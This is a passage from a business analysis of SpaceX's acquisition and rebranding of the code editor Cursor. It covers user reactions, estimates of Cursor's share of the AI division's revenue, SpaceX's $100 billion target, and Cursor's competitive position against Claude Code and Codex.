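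The older Grok Build's handling of users' files is a more serious problem. Willison found remnants in its source code of a feature that had uploaded everything to Google's cloud storage, though SpaceXAI seemed to have disabled it by then. In July, Cursor's customers had little reason to worry about this, because Grok Build was another company's product, but now their editor has the same name. A security team that looks up Grok Build before approving it may find the old reports and think they are about the editor. The reports are poor evidence about the current software, but SpaceX will have to explain that to cautious customers, which it could have avoided by keeping the old name. The Grok name also adds to the doubts Ehsan raised about neutrality.

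SpaceX could have had most of the practical benefits while keeping the name programmers already knew. It could have moved the terminal tool onto Cursor's harness and called both products Cursor, or sold the editor as "Cursor by SpaceX". Either would have ended the duplication. The new name's particular benefit is publicity for Grok, which is worth having only if Cursor's reputation makes developers think better of Grok, rather than Grok's making them think worse of Cursor. Keeping the Cursor logo was an easy way to limit that risk, and suggests that SpaceX still saw some value in the old brand.

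### How developers, customers and investors responded

Most of the available reactions are individual comments, and many predate the new name. In August, when the plan to phase out the Cursor brand leaked, 凤凰网 quoted a Reddit user who called the purchase the craziest move in AI coding so far and thought Cursor's product and SpaceX's computing capacity could make a strong combination.

*Grok Is Killing Cursor* (Schmalbach, 2026) was much more critical. Schmalbach, a freelance software developer, wrote in October that SpaceX had been pushing Grok on every Cursor user since the purchase, and that this was slowly killing the product. The main complaint was that the usage included in new subscription plans from 12 October covered only Grok. Another user had complained that Grok came up as the model in every new chat, though a third called Grok 4.5 a clear upgrade and praised its low cost. These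 are anecdotes from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they can't show what Cursor's more than a million users think.

Schmalbach's point about the plans deserves more attention than the name does. If a subscription includes only Grok, a developer who prefers Claude presumably has to pay extra for it, even though it is still available. Suppose the subscription costs $20 and the developer uses $15 worth of Claude each month, for a total of $35. Switching to Grok would save that $15, which is a much stronger incentive than a new app name. SpaceX announced no changes to prices or plans on 30 November, so any such terms stayed in place.

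Investors' reaction is even harder to interpret. SpaceX's shares rose 3.24% on the day of the announcement, to $137.92, but Ehsan found no source that connected the rise with the new name. The gain of $4.33 a share added almost $59 billion to SpaceX's market value, nearly as much as the price of Cursor. A name change can't plausibly have added that much, so other news or ordinary trading must explain most of the gain.

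No large business customer appears to have said publicly that it would leave or stay because of the name. Less than a week has passed, and big organisations usually reconsider their software when a contract comes up for renewal, so their silence is weak evidence of approval. The change also gave them little to renegotiate, because their contracts with Anysphere can continue and the editor works as it did before. Many of them won't have to do anything about the new name until 7 December, when they will have to replace @Cursor with @Build.

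## Sales, costs and market position after the purchase

SpaceX's AI division nearly tripled its revenue in the first quarter that included Cursor, but Cursor probably supplied only about a tenth of the increase. Most of the rest came from renting out computers.

### The second quarter, before SpaceX owned Cursor

In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $2.56 billion, 247% more than a year earlier, and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a loss of $2.47 billion for the first quarter. Computing rentals brought in $1.6 billion of the second-quarter revenue, leaving about $960 million from everything else, including Grok subscriptions and the social network X.

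The division also had $15.83 billion in capital spending, mostly on chips and data centres, which was more than six times its revenue. None of these figures includes Cursor's sales, so they provide a baseline for judging what the purchase added.

### The third quarter, with 48 days of Cursor

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October. Gerut reports that AI revenue reached $7.56 billion, above the $6.47 billion analysts had expected, and that SpaceX now calls the division "Super Intelligence". The division outsold Starlink for the first time in 2026, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026).

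The $7.56 billion is a total for the whole division, so Cursor's part needs an estimate. SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the quarter:

Cursor's contribution = annualized revenue × 48 ÷ 365

The difficulty is choosing a figure for Cursor's annualized revenue. The last widely reported figure was $3 billion in May, but Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimated $4 billion for the same month. Cursor was also still growing, so the table includes a higher figure. The table uses about $5 billion for Anthropic's payments.

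| Cursor's annualized revenue | Cursor's contribution | Share of AI revenue | Left after Cursor and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $395 million | 5% | $2.1 billion |
| $4 billion | $526 million | 7% | $2.0 billion |
| $5 billion | $658 million | 9% | $1.9 billion |

Just before the purchase closed, Mullick (2026) wrote in *SpaceX's $60 billion cursor bet could fuel AI growth* that Cursor could add billions of dollars in revenue. That is right for a full year, but Cursor added perhaps half a billion dollars in the third quarter.

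Sacra's title also overstates Cursor's role. The AI division would have overtaken Starlink's division without the purchase, because its $2.3 billion lead in the third quarter was several times what Cursor could have contributed.

Even without Cursor, the division's income from sources other than Anthropic (last column) roughly doubled from about $1 billion in the second quarter. Some of it may be rent from other tenants, and some may be from Grok, which SpaceX would have been selling anyway.

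### How buying a company raises reported growth

When one company buys another, it adds the acquired company's sales to its own from the day the deal closes and does not change its earlier results. Its reported growth therefore includes sales the acquired company was already making. The table shows the effect for the AI division, assuming that Cursor's annualized revenue stayed at $3 billion.

| Method | Second quarter | Third quarter | Growth |
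|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion | 195% |
| Without Cursor in either quarter | $2.56 billion | $7.17 billion | 180% |
| With Cursor in both full quarters | $3.31 billion | $7.92 billion | 139% |

The second row is the best measure of the division's own growth, which was still extraordinary at 180% in three months. The third row shows the combined business's growth, which is much lower because Cursor's sales raise the starting figure and the example assumes they stayed flat. If Cursor grew during the summer, as it probably did, the true figure is somewhat higher.

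The fourth quarter will have a similar distortion because SpaceX will own Cursor for all 92 days instead of 48. Cursor's reported contribution will nearly double, from $395 million to $756 million, even if it gains no customers. Subtracting this increase from any sharp rise in software revenue in the next results would show how much of the rise came from other sources.

### Profit and spending

SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion in the third quarter. Gerut reported that Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of that, so the AI and rocket divisions together made about $0.4 billion. The AI division had lost $1.26 billion in the previous quarter, so either its results improved a great deal or the rocket business suddenly became very profitable.

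Rent is probably why the division went from a $1.26 billion loss to a profit within seven weeks. SpaceX already had many of the computers, so much of each extra dollar from a tenant is profit. Cursor is more likely to have reduced the division's profit. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍's Chinese-language history of the company from before the purchase closed, describes its gross margin as persistently negative. Cheaper models may have improved the margin since then, but not enough to explain the division's move into profit.

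SpaceX also took on Cursor's staff costs, including about $3.8 billion of stock units that employees had not yet earned. If employees earn these units evenly over four years, the cost is about $950 million a year, or $125 million for the 48 days. That would be almost a third of Cursor's estimated revenue for the period, not counting salaries and computing costs.

The cost of Cursor's share awards is easy to miss because companies often leave share-based pay out of their preferred profit figures. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) gives earnings of 45 cents a share before stock compensation and certain other costs, and 35 cents after them. Cursor's awards are part of that 10-cent difference.

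Cursor's costs are small compared with SpaceX's spending on data centres, though. SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to Boucher. Two quarters of spending at that rate would exceed the $60 billion price of Cursor. SpaceX had $51.3 billion of cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, so it had good reason to pay for Cursor in shares.

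### The $100 billion target

Musk wants SpaceX to reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by December 2026. According to Fortune, Johnsen said in August that the computing contracts and Cursor put the target within reach. *SpaceX postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global by Patra and Kapadia (2026), reported that SpaceX expected computing services to make up the largest part. Cursor's part would be minor, since even $4 billion is 4% of the target.

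Third-quarter revenue of $14.58 billion comes to $58.3 billion a year. SpaceX needs about $8.3 billion of revenue in December to reach the target, compared with a third-quarter average of $4.9 billion a month. The table adds the increases that seem reasonably likely.

| Source | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's third-quarter rate | $58.3 billion |
| Anthropic's rent rising to $3.1 billion a month | + $17.1 billion |
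| Google's rent at the full rate | + $11.0 billion |
| Another quarter of Starlink growth like the last | + $3.8 billion |
| Cursor for a full quarter, at $3 billion a year | + $1.4 billion |
| Total | $91.6 billion |

The figure for Google is the least certain. Sacra put the Anthropic and Google contracts at roughly $26 billion a year, and Anthropic's original contract was for $15 billion, which leaves about $11 billion for Google. If Google was already paying part of that in the third quarter, the increase is smaller.

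On these assumptions, SpaceX would fall about $8 billion short of the target. Cursor's annualized revenue would have to exceed $11 billion, nearly four times the May figure, to close the gap alone. Some investors expected that revenue to pass $7 billion by the end of the year, according to 鲍, which would close about half of the gap. SpaceX could close the rest by renting its computers to more customers, so the target is difficult but possible to reach.

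SpaceX still listed its expected annualized revenue among the forecasts in its October filing, and the result should be clear when it reports on the fourth quarter in early 2027. A strong December would not mean that SpaceX had brought in $100 billion over the year. It brought in about $22 billion in the second and third quarters combined, and most of its growth since then depends on rent from customers who can leave at a few months' notice.

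Musk's even larger goal is annual revenue of $1 trillion by 2030, which The Next Web described as roughly tenfold growth in four years. Cursor would have to become a very different business to contribute much of that revenue.

### Cursor against Claude Code and Codex

Cursor was once the stronger party in its relationship with Anthropic. An employee quoted in 鲍's history said that Cursor's use of Claude supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in Cursor's early days. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor's managers that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial product.

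Cursor was losing its lead before SpaceX had any say in the company. On 5 January 2026 Truell called an urgent staff meeting to say that Cursor had to develop its own models. By February Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about $0.5 billion more than Cursor. The deal with SpaceX followed three and a half months after the meeting.

The newest figures are for business spending. Companies spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two suppliers took 70% of it, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. One supplier alone had more than half. These measures count different things:

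| Measure | Date | Amount | What it counts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Annualized revenue of one tool | 鲍 |
| Cursor | February 2026 | About $2 billion | Annualized revenue | 鲍 |
| Cursor | May 2026 | About $4 billion | Estimate of annualized revenue | Sacra |
| Cursor | June 2026 | About $2.6 billion | Annualized revenue from businesses only | Reuters, from company data |
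| All suppliers | 2026 | $34 billion | Business spending on AI coding | Rojas, on the news site GCN |

The leading supplier's share is more than $17 billion, over six times Cursor's business revenue in June, so the leader can't be Cursor. It is probably Anthropic, given Claude Code's earlier lead. Cursor's $2.6 billion would be about 8% of the market, or a quarter of the $10 billion that went to suppliers outside the top two.

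This comparison is rough because it sets an annualized rate from June against spending for the whole year. It may also count some money twice. If a business pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it to run Claude, a survey could count the money toward either company or both.

Still, these problems can't explain such a large difference. Cursor's revenue was about four-fifths of Claude Code's in February, but by November it was probably well under a third of the leader's, even on a generous estimate. Cursor kept growing, but it seems to have fallen behind because the market grew much faster.

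Codex is harder to compare with Cursor because OpenAI includes it in ChatGPT subscriptions. Subscribers may use Codex heavily or not at all, so any revenue figure for it depends on how much of the subscription price OpenAI assigns to it.

Cursor's relative decline began before the deal, so it would be unfair to blame SpaceX for most of it. The purchase was supposed to reverse the decline, but the sales figures so far show no sign of that. The joint Grok models were close to the best in August, but Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead again by the end of October.

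### Customers won and lost

Since the purchase closed, no large customer appears to have announced that it was joining or leaving Cursor. The evidence is mostly posts by individual developers, which have been a poor guide to Cursor's revenue before. Early in the year, many developers wrote on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code, but Cursor's annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion in February to a reported $2.7 billion around the middle of the year. Some of those developers did leave, but new customers and larger contracts more than made up for the lost revenue.

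Users had more reason to leave after August. OpenAI refused to supply new models for three months, and the subscription plans introduced in October favoured Grok. SpaceX probably lost at least some customers as a result.

Large businesses have probably not had much chance to leave yet. Cursor's revenue from them grew a hundredfold during 2025, so it must have signed many of its contracts late that year. If those were one-year contracts, many will come up for renewal in the winter of 2026–27, the first winter under SpaceX. The most useful figure SpaceX could publish is how much last year's customers are spending now. For example, if they paid $100 million a year ago, a rise to $130 million would suggest they are satisfied enough to buy more, while a fall to $80 million would point to a problem even if new sales kept total revenue growing.

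### What the sellers' shares are worth

Cursor's former shareholders have done fairly well since closing, at least on paper. They received about 391 million SpaceX shares, including those for vested stock units, at an average price of about $129 each.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of the sellers' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average before closing | About $129 | $50.4 billion |
| 20 October | $147.79 | $57.8 billion |
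| 30 November | $137.92 | $53.9 billion |

The October price comes from *Earnings call transcript* (2026), a summary by Investing.com. By the end of November, the sellers had gained about $3.5 billion, or 7%, but most could not yet sell their shares to collect the gain.

Newer price data also supports the $129 estimate. The shares closed at $125.33 on 4 August, the day before the seven-day averaging period began, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), so Google's much higher figure from early August was probably out of date.

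SpaceX's shares rose 9.4% on 4 August, adding about $140 billion to its market value, more than twice the purchase price of Cursor. After SpaceX reported its results that evening, the shares fell by as much as 11%, to around half their June peak, as investors worried about the company's spending. None of these price changes is good evidence about Cursor.

The share price alone can't show how investors judged the Cursor purchase, because several larger matters also moved it in the autumn. The shares rose after the October results, when Musk also said that a merger between SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea" and that the two boards had set up a committee to study it. The release of those results also allowed earlier shareholders to sell roughly 900 million more shares, more than twice as many as SpaceX issued for Cursor.
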